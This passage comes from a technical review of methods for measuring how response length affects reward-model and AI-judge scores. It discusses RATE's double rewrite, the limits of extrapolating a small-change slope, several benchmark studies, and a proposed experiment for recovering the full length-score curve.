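| Short response | $r(\text{Re}(y,1))-r(y)$ | $r(\text{Re}(y,1))-r(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0))$ |
| Long response | $r(y)-r(\text{Re}(y,0))$ | $r(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1))-r(\text{Re}(y,0))$ |

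Averaging over the short responses estimates the effect on the untreated, and averaging over the long ones estimates the effect on the treated.

To show when this works, Reber and colleagues divide the features of a response into three parts. $W$ is the target attribute, here 1 for long and 0 for short. $Z$ contains everything that the rewriter always leaves alone, such as the topic. $\xi$ contains everything that it might change by accident, such as spelling. They then make two assumptions:

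1. After any rewrite, the accidental features are a random draw $\tilde\xi$ from a distribution that does not depend on the direction of the rewrite.
2. The score is a sum, $r = r_1(W,Z)+r_2(\xi)$, so an accidental change is worth the same number of points in a long response as in a short one. (Both parts may also depend on the prompt.)

For any response, the expected double-rewrite difference is then

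$$\big(r_1(1,Z)+E[r_2(\tilde\xi)]\big)-\big(r_1(0,Z)+E[r_2(\tilde\xi)]\big)=r_1(1,Z)-r_1(0,Z),$$

which is the effect of length with everything else held fixed. The rewriter doesn't have to make the same mistakes both times, as long as they are worth the same on average. Given independent responses and bounded scores, the estimates are unbiased, and their error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses.

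A single rewrite leaves an error of $r_2(\xi)-E[r_2(\tilde\xi)]$ for a long response and the opposite error for a short one. If half of the responses are long and spelling mistakes are equally common in long and short responses, these errors cancel in the overall average, but not in the effects on the treated and untreated. If mistakes are more common in one group, the errors do not cancel in the overall average.

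### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues first tested RATE on an attribute that should not matter: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, then rewrote that version. Neither rewrite had mistakes, and both scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for this review is therefore −2, and the double-rewrite estimate is zero. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers added more mistakes, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

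The other test with a known answer concerned length. In place of a reward model, the researchers used a classifier that scores how positive a review is, which should not depend on the review's length. They selected about 9,000 reviews in different proportions, from an even mix to a set in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate of length's effect rose steeply as length and positivity became more correlated. Both rewrite estimates stayed close to zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards while the double-rewrite estimate did not change.

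These are good tests of whether RATE reports an effect that does not exist, but weaker evidence that it can measure the size of a real one. An extra fact about a film probably has little effect on a sentiment classifier's score, so the test would not detect a rewriter that adds facts whenever it lengthens a review. In a third test, RATE's estimate of the effect of helpfulness on a reward model's score stayed nearly constant as the researchers made helpfulness and complexity more correlated, but nobody knows the true size of that effect.

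Finally, the researchers applied RATE to several of the leading reward models of the time. The naive estimates of the effect of length were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates, so the researchers concluded that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. NCSOFT had trained one of the models to correct several suspected biases of another, FsfairX, including its preference for length. According to the double-rewrite estimates, the improvement on length was smaller than the naive estimates suggested, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

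### Whether the assumptions hold for length

A rewriter makes the error of correcting spelling in both directions. Length is a harder case, because the rewriter has to add material to lengthen a response and delete material to shorten it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses RATE's double rewrite with almost the same instructions. It illustrates its length treatment with a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise and a 41-word version that adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and cortisol.

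Suppose the true effect of length is 0.2, but the rewriter also adds a fact that raises the score by 0.3 whenever it lengthens a response, and deletes such a fact whenever it shortens one. Every comparison then gives an effect of 0.5, whether it uses one rewrite or two, and a larger dataset would only make this wrong estimate more precise. Reber and colleagues suggest checking whether a second rewrite restores the original distribution of scores. In this example the second rewrite would restore it perfectly, so the check can detect some faulty rewrites but cannot show that only length has changed.

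The ratings that He and colleagues collected suggest that rewrite errors depend on direction. GPT-5-mini added a behaviour to one response in a pair or removed it from the other, and two AI judges rated from 1 to 10 how well each rewrite changed that behaviour and nothing else. With a plain instruction, additions averaged 9.38 and 9.44, and removals averaged 7.97 and 8.43. Giving the rewriter the exact passages to edit, and dropping behaviours that did not clearly distinguish the two responses, raised the removal averages to 9.32 and 9.19. The gap may be different for length, because the study tested behaviours such as answering the question first, and because the additions and removals started from different responses.

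Deleted content is also hard to recover. One of Reber and colleagues' helpfulness examples starts with a list of five hit songs. GPT-4o made it less helpful by reducing it to "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When asked to make that more helpful, GPT-4o added a friendly opening but no songs. The single-rewrite estimate is 0.043 and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.009. A rewriter could similarly shorten a long answer and then lengthen it again with filler. The double-rewrite comparison would still be fair in the sense that both versions lack the deleted facts. But it would measure the gain from padding a stripped answer, which equals the effect of the original answer's length only if the additivity assumption holds.

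The paper lists eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a set of plain-language explanations, with their scores from the reward model ArmoRM. Averaging the scores gives these estimates.

| | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Four short answers (effect on the untreated) | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Four long answers (effect on the treated) | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| All eight | 0.019 | 0.002 |

The naive difference in score between the long and short originals is 0.014. The two rewrites together raised the scores of the short answers by 0.025 on average and lowered those of the long answers by 0.009. This is consistent with GPT-4o tidying up the short answers and losing some content from the long ones, but eight answers are too few to be sure of either.

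Kim and colleagues checked the rewrites with another model, but such checks can miss changes in meaning, especially in large rewrites. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gave AI judges passages in which an edit had altered the meaning, either on its own or as part of a broader rewrite. The judges wrongly approved more of the altered passages when the edit was part of a broader rewrite. The increase ranged from 23 percentage points for GLM to 60 for DeepSeek, with Qwen and Gemma in between. In one case, DeepSeek flagged a change from "often" to "always" but called it minor and approved the passage. A checklist helped a lot, although Gemma still approved 19 of 80 altered passages.

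### What the two levels average over

An instruction to write "longer" does not specify how much longer, so the difference in length varies from one pair of versions to the next. One ELI5 answer, about shaking one's limbs after stretching, shows the difficulty.

| | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original (labelled short) | 71 | 0.113 |
| Rewrite (longer) | 117 | 0.127 |
| Second rewrite (shorter) | 56 | 0.138 |

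The single-rewrite estimate is a gain of 0.013 for 46 extra words, while the double-rewrite estimate is a loss of 0.011 for 61 extra words. Part of the difference may be due to GPT-4o's polishing, which RATE is meant to remove. But the second rewrite is also 15 words shorter than the original, so the two estimates compare different lengths. With a yes-or-no attribute, the original and the second rewrite would count as the same treatment.

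If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the lengths of the shorter and longer versions in a pair, and only length affects the score, the two-level estimate is

$$E[Y(A_1)-Y(A_0)]=\int E\big[Y'(t)\,\mathbf 1\{A_0<t\le A_1\}\big]\,dt,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the pair's lengths lie on either side of $t$ and 0 otherwise. The slope at 200 tokens therefore counts only in pairs with one version below 200 tokens and one above it, and a pair that is far apart contributes slopes from many more lengths than a pair that is close together.

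On the invented curve, suppose the rewriter lengthens one response from 50 to 75 tokens and another from 300 to 700. The first response's score rises by 0.25 and the second's falls by 0.20, so the two-level estimate is their average, 0.025. Dividing the total gain by the 425 tokens added gives 0.0001 per token, which mostly reflects the response that grew most. Averaging each response's gain per token gives 0.0048. If the rewriter extended the second response by only 25 tokens, the two-level estimate would rise to 0.12 with the same reward model.

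Two-level estimates from different rewriters are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers report the lengths of both versions. Reber and colleagues standardise their effects by dividing them by the spread of the scores. This makes effects comparable across reward models with different scales, but it does not adjust for how many words the rewriter added.

### Verbose solutions to mathematics problems

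For their school mathematics tests, Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. They then asked the same model for a verbose rewrite of the correct solution, at least two to three times as long. The correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose rewrites 477.

The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column gives the result for verbose solutions after a correction described below.

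| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Change (points) | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 75.5% |

The older DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for the verbose rewrites, not mathematical ability. Fein and colleagues attribute the drops for the four newer models to overcorrection, because the developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses.

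This is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't compare the same reward model before and after such curation. It also uses a single rewrite in one direction, so the results also reflect any other changes a fairly small language model made to the solutions. The researchers checked the answers in the original solutions but do not mention checking the rewrites, and tripling the length gives the model many chances to make mistakes. A second rewrite back to about 170 words would help. If the reward models also scored those shorter versions below the originals, at least part of the drop would come from the rewriting and not from the length.

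Fein and colleagues' correction averages the difference in the reward model's activations between verbose and concise solutions, then removes that direction before the model computes its score. For most of the models, this moved accuracy on verbose solutions close to accuracy on concise ones. Accuracy on concise solutions hardly changed, except for a small drop for DeBERTa. But if the score is a linear function of the activations, removing the average difference makes the two kinds of solution score the same on average in the data used to compute that difference. Accuracy would then recover whether the reward models had scored verbose solutions lower for their length, their style or their mistakes.

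Four of the five reward models scored the verbose mathematics solutions lower, yet all five have positive correlations between length and score on RewardBench2, from 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B to 0.61 for DeBERTa. An analyst who relied on these correlations would conclude that all five models reward length. RewardBench2 covers many tasks besides mathematics, which could explain some of this disagreement. But the within-prompt correlations on school mathematics, given earlier, would not have revealed the penalty either, because they are close to zero for these four models.

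### Whether length bias is an artefact

Reber and colleagues' results support the claim that naive comparisons exaggerate the effect of length. A small average effect does not establish the stronger claim that reward models hardly respond to length, because gains for some responses can cancel losses for others. The mathematics results also show that reward models can respond strongly and in opposite directions to a large rewrite.

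Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models preferred longer versions even with the double rewrite. GPT-4o answered 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, lengthened each answer and then shortened the longer version again. Four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time on average. A majority of human raters preferred it in only 33.7% of cases. With 100 questions, chance could shift a share by up to about ten points, so the 60.1% is weak evidence that these reward models prefer length. The 26-point gap between the models and people is much too large to be due to chance.

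In Hu and colleagues' test, people preferred detailed answers to concise ones, but the instruction there was to add detail. Here GPT-4o was told only to add length, and people mostly thought the result was worse. A reward model that scored answers as these people did would have a negative double-rewrite effect, so even an estimate of zero could mean that the model scores long answers too highly.

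The 60.1% is also compatible with a small average effect. If lengthening 100 answers raises the scores of 60 by 0.1 and lowers the scores of the other 40 by 0.15, the longer version scores higher 60% of the time, but the average effect is zero. The percentage matters to a developer who uses the reward model to choose between two drafts, while the average effect is how much the average score would change if every answer became longer.

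## Whether a small-change slope predicts the effect of a large change

Many rewrite experiments double or triple the length of an answer, while most regressions report a slope. Developers often have one and need the other, for example to predict the effect of a prompt that doubles the length, or to turn a rewrite effect into a penalty per token. Multiplying the slope or dividing the rewrite effect works only if the curve of score against length is close to straight between the two lengths, and if the added material is of the same kind in both cases.

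### How fast the error grows

For a response of length $a$ and a smooth curve, Taylor's theorem gives

$$Y(a+\delta)-Y(a)=\delta\,Y'(a)+\tfrac12\,\delta^2\,Y''(t)$$

for some length $t$ between $a$ and $a+\delta$. The first term is the slope times the change in length, and the second is the error from using it as a prediction. $Y''$ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. If the curvature never exceeds $M$ in size, the error is at most $\tfrac12M\delta^2$. The same limit holds for the average over all responses, so it also applies to predicting a shift effect from the average derivative effect.

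Suppose a response of $L$ tokens scores $0.004L-0.000004L^2$. The slope at 200 tokens is 0.0024 per token, and the score peaks at 500 tokens.

| Tokens added to 200 | Gain predicted from the slope | True gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.0236 | 0.0004 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 600 | 1.44 | 0 | 1.44 |

When the change in length increases 20-fold, from 10 tokens to 200, the error increases 400-fold. The error grows from under 2% of the predicted gain to a third of it.

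Dividing a large effect by the number of tokens added has the same problem. Doubling a 200-token response raises its score by 0.32, or 0.0016 per token. That is the average slope between 200 and 400 tokens, and it is a third less than the slope at 200. Shortening and lengthening the response by the same amount gives a better estimate of the slope at 200, because the errors from curvature cancel. Versions of 150 and 250 tokens score 0.51 and 0.75, and the difference divided by 100 is 0.0024, exactly the slope at 200.

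If the curve bends sharply instead of smoothly, as FiMi-RM's does where it flattens near 100 tokens, the slope below the bend predicts the effect of a change well until the change crosses the bend. The error then grows with the distance past the bend. This is why adding 50 tokens in the four-response example gained 0.169 instead of the predicted 0.244.

Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend replacing derivatives with the change in the prediction for a stated change in the input when the function is curved. This avoids extending a slope, but a single difference doesn't show the curve's shape between the two inputs. In the table, adding 600 tokens leaves the score unchanged, although it first rises by 0.36 and then falls back. To capture this shape, Scholbeck and colleagues also measure how closely the curve follows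 a straight line between the two points. Large steps also raise the problem of support, since they may give some units a dose that *Optimally weighted average derivative effects* (2023) calls unrealistic.

The choice of scale can remove much of the curvature. If the score is $b\ln L$, doubling the length $L$ raises it by $0.69b$. The slope per token predicts a gain of $b$, which is 44% too high, while the slope per unit of log length predicts the gain exactly. In Hu and colleagues' test with requested lengths, the two shortest sets of answers averaged 146 and 355 words and won 20.7% and 47.3% of comparisons. To check the effect of scale on these real verdicts, the table extends a straight line through those two points on three scales.

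| Average words | Actual win rate | Line in win rate | Line in log-odds | Line in log-odds, using log length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 541 | 62.6% | 71.0% | 72.9% | 61.7% |
| 708 | 71.2% | 92.2% | 87.8% | 70.1% |
| 913 | 67.0% | 118.3% | 96.0% | 76.9% |

The line in win rate passes 100%, which is impossible. The line in log-odds stays below 100% but is still 29 points too high for the longest answers. With log length, the prediction is off by about one point at 541 and 708 words but by 10 points at 913, where the actual win rate had started to fall. The close fit may be partly luck, since it rests on five averages from one judge. An analyst with only the two shortest sets could not have predicted the downturn.

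### Training steps and new prompts

A single step of training changes a model's outputs only slightly, so the slope at their current lengths shows whether the reward favors longer or shorter outputs at that point. Over many steps, the slope changes along with the lengths. In the invented example, a model that starts at 200 tokens and follows only the reward for length would stop near 500, where the slope reaches zero. Extrapolating from the slope at 200 tokens would instead predict that the reward keeps rising with length, so a developer who wants to anticipate changes in length has to measure the slope again as the outputs grow. Treating a training step as a small change is also imperfect, because some training methods score several drafts of an answer against one another, and those drafts can differ greatly in length.

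A new system prompt or house style changes response length in one jump. The developer then needs the difference in score between the old and new lengths, which the slope at the old length may predict poorly.

Rothenhäusler and Yu prove that in certain settings, a slope (the effect of a small shift in dose) can be estimated with less error than the contrast between two fixed doses. They also show that confounding in a small part of the population affects this estimate relatively little. But scaling up a precise slope can still give a bad prediction for a much longer or shorter response.

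### The same answers lengthened in four ways

Even if the score rises in a straight line with length, the slope from a small change doesn't help predict the effect of a large change that adds different material. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested this with 545 students' answers to questions about workplace and study situations. Their scoring system uses language models from the GPT-5 series to check for signs of skills such as collaboration, and a regression to turn the results into a score from 1 to 5. They added four kinds of text to every answer.

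| Text added | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 |
| A stock phrase about being respectful | 66.0 | 3.28 |
| A sentence retelling the situation | 95.7 | 3.12 |
| A second copy of the answer | 107.4 | 2.82 |

Adding the 12-word stock phrase raised the score by 0.17 points. At that rate, 53 more words would raise it by about 0.76, but adding a second copy of the answer, which was 53 words long, lowered it by 0.29. Retelling the situation added 42 words and had almost no effect. The direction of the effect may also depend on the scoring system. Walsh and Ivan cite an earlier study in which copying the answer raised the scores from an older kind of automated scorer by 0.93 on a six-point scale.

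They also varied an attribute other than length, altering each character with a probability that rose in ten steps from 5% to 50%. The average score was 3.21 at 10%, 2.98 at 30%, 2.24 at 40% and 1.70 at 50%. If they had tested only the original and the 10% version, a straight line through those two scores would have predicted 3.61 at 50%, which gets both the direction and the size of the change wrong.

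### A slope from three prompts, applied to ten models

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, estimated a slope from large changes in length and used it as a correction. Their benchmark has 852 standardised clinical scenarios and 365 real-world ones based on laboratory reports, all in Chinese. An AI judge, gpt-oss-120b, checks each answer against criteria written by physicians. An answer's score is the share of available points it earns, but an answer with any safety-critical error scores zero.

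To study length, they had two models interpret a third of the scenarios under three prompts: one asked for a concise but complete interpretation, one didn't mention length, and one asked for a detailed interpretation. The median answer grew from 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max. For each model and type of scenario, they fitted a straight line to the three average scores. The table gives the slopes in points per 1,000 characters, on a 100-point scale, with 95% intervals.

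| Model | Standardised scenarios | Real-world scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.9 (5.6 to 10.4) | 5.2 (3.3 to 7.1) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 4.2 (2.4 to 6.0) | 5.7 (3.3 to 8.3) |

The average of the four is 5.8 points. This is about twice the 2.9 points per 1,000 characters in the HealthBench adjustment that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues applied, so a slope from one medical benchmark may not suit another. Zhao, Yang and colleagues then adjusted every answer from ten models by

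$$S_{\text{adj}}=\max\big(0,\;S-\beta(L-L_0)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the average slope and $L_0$ is the median length of all ten models' answers (1,151 characters for standardised scenarios and 1,730 for real-world ones). Answers with a safety-critical error stayed at zero.

| Model | Average characters | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 1,261 | 52.6 | 53.1 |
| OpenEvidence | 1,695 | 40.2 | 38.5 |
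| Kimi-K3 | 1,088 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 2,277 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 889 | 34.5 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1,776 | 33.8 | 31.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,045 | 32.5 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,594 | 30.7 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 1,018 | 28.8 | 30.0 |
| Spark X2 | 1,400 | 24.0 | 24.2 |

The ranking did not change on the real-world scenarios alone, and it changed only a little on the standardised ones (rank correlation 0.93). With both sets combined, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, which writes the most, fell from fourth to seventh.

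The researchers caution that the slope combines the instruction's effects on length and content, and that a detailed answer has more chances to meet a criterion. They call the adjusted scores a sensitivity analysis because the slope comes from two models, and they say the adjustment does not remove the influence of length.

A line fitted to three averages also gives little information about the shape of the curve. If the three lengths are equally spaced, the middle average doesn't affect the slope, so a curve that rises steeply and then flattens can have the same fitted slope as a straight line. The intervals come from resampling the scenarios, so they measure how much the slope depends on the choice of scenarios, but not whether a straight line is right.

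Applying the slope to other models is a further extrapolation, and the result depends on which model the slope comes from. On the standardised scenarios, Doubao's answers average 1,030 characters above the reference length, for which DeepSeek's slope would deduct 8.2 points and Qwen's only 4.3. The minimum score of zero also means that the adjustment treats long and short answers differently. If an answer to a standardised scenario meets no criterion and makes no safety-critical error, it gains 3.7 points at 500 characters but loses nothing at 2,000.

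The effect of length may also depend on the judge's relation to the answer's author. In Ansari and colleagues' medical rankings, judges favoured their own answers to physicians' questions less when those answers were longer than usual, but favoured their own answers more in longer-than-usual consultations. A single slope shared by all pairings of judge and author would miss both patterns.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found a case where the association between length and score within questions did not predict the difference in score between two models whose answers differed greatly in length. The two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese examinations, and the same six configurations graded the answers against a rubric. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with a median rank correlation of 0.60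 to 0.74 depending on the judge. But Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's (about 520 characters against 230), and the two models' average scores were within 0.01 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Luna's own average rose from 0.790 to 0.934 with more reasoning effort, while the length of its answers barely changed.

Lin concludes that the judges reward the criteria an answer covers, and that length is only a proxy for this coverage within a question. The results fit this conclusion well, but data from only two models cannot rule out that Sonnet's answers were slightly worse and a length bonus made up the difference. Lengthening Luna's answers without covering more criteria would test this directly.

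### Direction and size in legal comparisons

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern in which a small-change slope would predict too small an effect. The judges were 51 practising lawyers, so the results may not apply to AI judges. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, under prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate depth, precision, completeness and similar qualities. The excellent version was typically twice as long as the intermediate one, and the better version was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. The lawyers chose the better version 66.9% of the time.

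| Difference in words | Comparisons | Better version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 3–337 | 383 | 64.0% |
| 337–595 | 383 | 67.1% |
| 596–961 | 382 | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 | 382 | 65.7% |

The win rate is almost the same in the last row as in the first, although every gap in the last row is at least 2.8 times as large as any gap in the first. If the log-odds grew in proportion to the gap, the win rate in the last row would be above 80%. A regression also found no clear relation between the size of the gap and the choice (p = 0.21). The slope from these comparisons would therefore predict that length hardly matters.

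The researchers then reversed which text was longer, keeping the difference in length the same. If the excellent version had 1,000 words and the weaker one 500, they had the model write a new 1,500-word version of the weaker one. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs, having already compared the original versions.

| Comparison | Excellent preferred, original lengths | Excellent preferred, after reversal | Drop in points (95% interval) |
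|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Excellent and good | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

To divide the preference into parts, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps the excellent version exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

$$p_{\text{before}}=0.5+Q+L,\qquad p_{\text{after}}=0.5+Q-L.$$

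Half the drop, 13.3 points, is then associated with length ($L$). This is about two thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage and leaves 7.0 points for everything else ($Q$). The interval for the remaining share is wide, from 6% to 57%, and does not account for similarities between judgments of the same task.

Together, the two analyses suggest that the lawyers responded more to which text was longer than to how much longer it was. The curve would then be very steep where the lengths are equal and nearly flat on either side. A slope measured on the flat part would predict almost no effect from a change that reverses which text is longer, and a slope measured on the steep part would greatly overstate the effect of any larger change.

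The flat pattern has other explanations. Tasks that need long documents have large gaps in words even when the ratio of the lengths is ordinary, so if the lawyers noticed ratios, the absolute gap would predict their choices poorly. A reversal also changes more than length, because an intermediate version that becomes three times as long probably contains more useful analysis, so Yang and colleagues do not call the 13.3 points a bias. A fairer comparison of the effects of direction and size would randomise the gap within each task, with some new versions 5% longer than the excellent one and others 50% longer.

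### Requested and achieved lengths

An experiment that tests several response lengths requires a model that can write to a given length, and models often miss the target. Zarei and colleagues asked four models for summaries a tenth as long as the original article and counted how many first drafts came within 10% of the target.

| Model | First drafts within 10% of the target | Median first draft, as a share of the target | Average rounds needed |
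|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 60% | 93% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50% | 91% | 4.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 20% | 77% | 2.8 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7% | 23% | 5.1 |

An analyst using requested length would record GLM's drafts as more than four times their actual length. This error may grow as texts get longer. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found that three small models estimated the length of their own outputs less accurately for longer texts, whether measured in tokens, words or sentences. If so, a curve plotted against requested length would be stretched most at the long end.

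To enforce the target, Zarei and colleagues used a program that counted the words and sent the model feedback on how far off the count was, for up to 100 attempts. Only four of the 800 final summaries fell outside the range, and none by more than 17%.

Dividing the longer summary's advantage by the winner's average lead in length gives a misleading slope, because the lead is negative whenever the shorter summary wins, so positive and negative gaps partly cancel. As reported earlier, the longer summary's share of the decided pairs fell from 74% to 57%, while the winner's average lead shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one. Dividing the share's excess over 50% by these leads gives about 1.8 points per word before and 7 after, which would make the effect look much steeper for small differences. If the size of the gap had no bearing on who won, these figures would imply that the two summaries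 typically differed by about 28 words before and seven after. The advantage is then roughly one point per word in both cases. This calculation is rough and does not remove the confounding with writing quality.

Enforcing a length can also change the content. When a draft was too short, as most were, the program prompted the model to use the spare words for "more important details". Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees length but not meaning, though they found almost no correlation between the number of revisions and how strongly the judges preferred one summary.

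### An experiment that would recover the curve

Combining the useful parts of these studies gives a design that could estimate the whole curve for an AI judge or reward model:

1. Take one response to each of a large number of prompts, drawn from the tasks that matter to the developer.
2. Rewrite each response to several target lengths, such as 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 4 times the original. Also rewrite it at its original length, to measure the effect of rewording.
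3. Make a separate set of rewrites for each kind of material, such as repetition, explanation and new facts.
4. Count the words with a program, return rewrites that miss the target, and record the length of the version that is finally kept.
5. Score every version and subtract the score of the rewrite at the original length.
6. For each kind of material, fit a curve that can bend and turn, and calculate its intervals by resampling whole prompts.
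7. Use the versions at 0.9 and 1.1 times the original length to predict the gain from doubling, and compare it with the measured gain.

Fitting a curve directly to the achieved lengths recorded in step 4 could bring back some confounding. The researcher chooses the target length, but the achieved length may depend on the response, because a rich topic gives the rewriter more to add. It is safer to average the scores for each target and plot them at the average length achieved for that target. An experiment can also have fewer distinct levels than its nominal dose suggests. *BabelJudge* (2026) pads responses with repeated sentences at an adjustable severity $s$. It adds $\lceil s(0.5+s)\rceil$ of them, so for severities between 0 and 1 it adds one sentence up to about 0.78 and two above that.

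Resampling whole prompts matters because all versions of a response share its topic and quirks, so 14 versions of each of 500 responses are not 7,000 independent observations. Lin resamples whole questions for this reason, and Zhao, Yang and colleagues likewise keep each scenario's answers together.

The check in step 7 multiplies the average difference between the 1.1 and 0.9 versions by five, because their lengths differ by a fifth of the original. In the invented example at 200 tokens, the predicted gain is 0.48 and the measured gain is 0.32. The multiplication also makes the noise five times larger. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.4 across responses, 400 prompts give a prediction with a 95% interval of ±0.20, too wide to distinguish 0.48 from 0.32. With 3,600 prompts, the interval is ±0.07. Steps larger than 10% would need fewer prompts but would be more affected by the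 curvature, so the best step size depends on how noisy the scores are.

RATE's double rewrite could be extended to several lengths as well. This is a proposal, not an established method. The rewriter would first bring every response to a common starting form, such as a clean version at its original length, and then rewrite that version to each target. Every text in the comparison would have passed through the rewriter twice. If $\text{Re}(y,d)$ is a rewrite of response $y$ to $d$ times its original length, the effect of going from $d_1$ to $d_2$ would be the average of

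$$r\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),d_2)\big)-r\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),d_1)\big).$$

RATE's assumptions would have to hold at every target length. The rewriter's accidental changes would need to have the same distribution whether it adds 10% or quadruples the text, and to affect the score by the same amount at every length. This is plausible for corrected spelling but doubtful for lost or added facts. A partial test is to reach the same length by two routes, for example by expanding a 100-token version to 200 tokens and cutting a 400-token version to 200. If the expanded texts score lower on average, the rewriter probably lost something when it wrote the 100-token version and could not restore it. Equal scores would be some evidence that the content stayed the same, but not proof.
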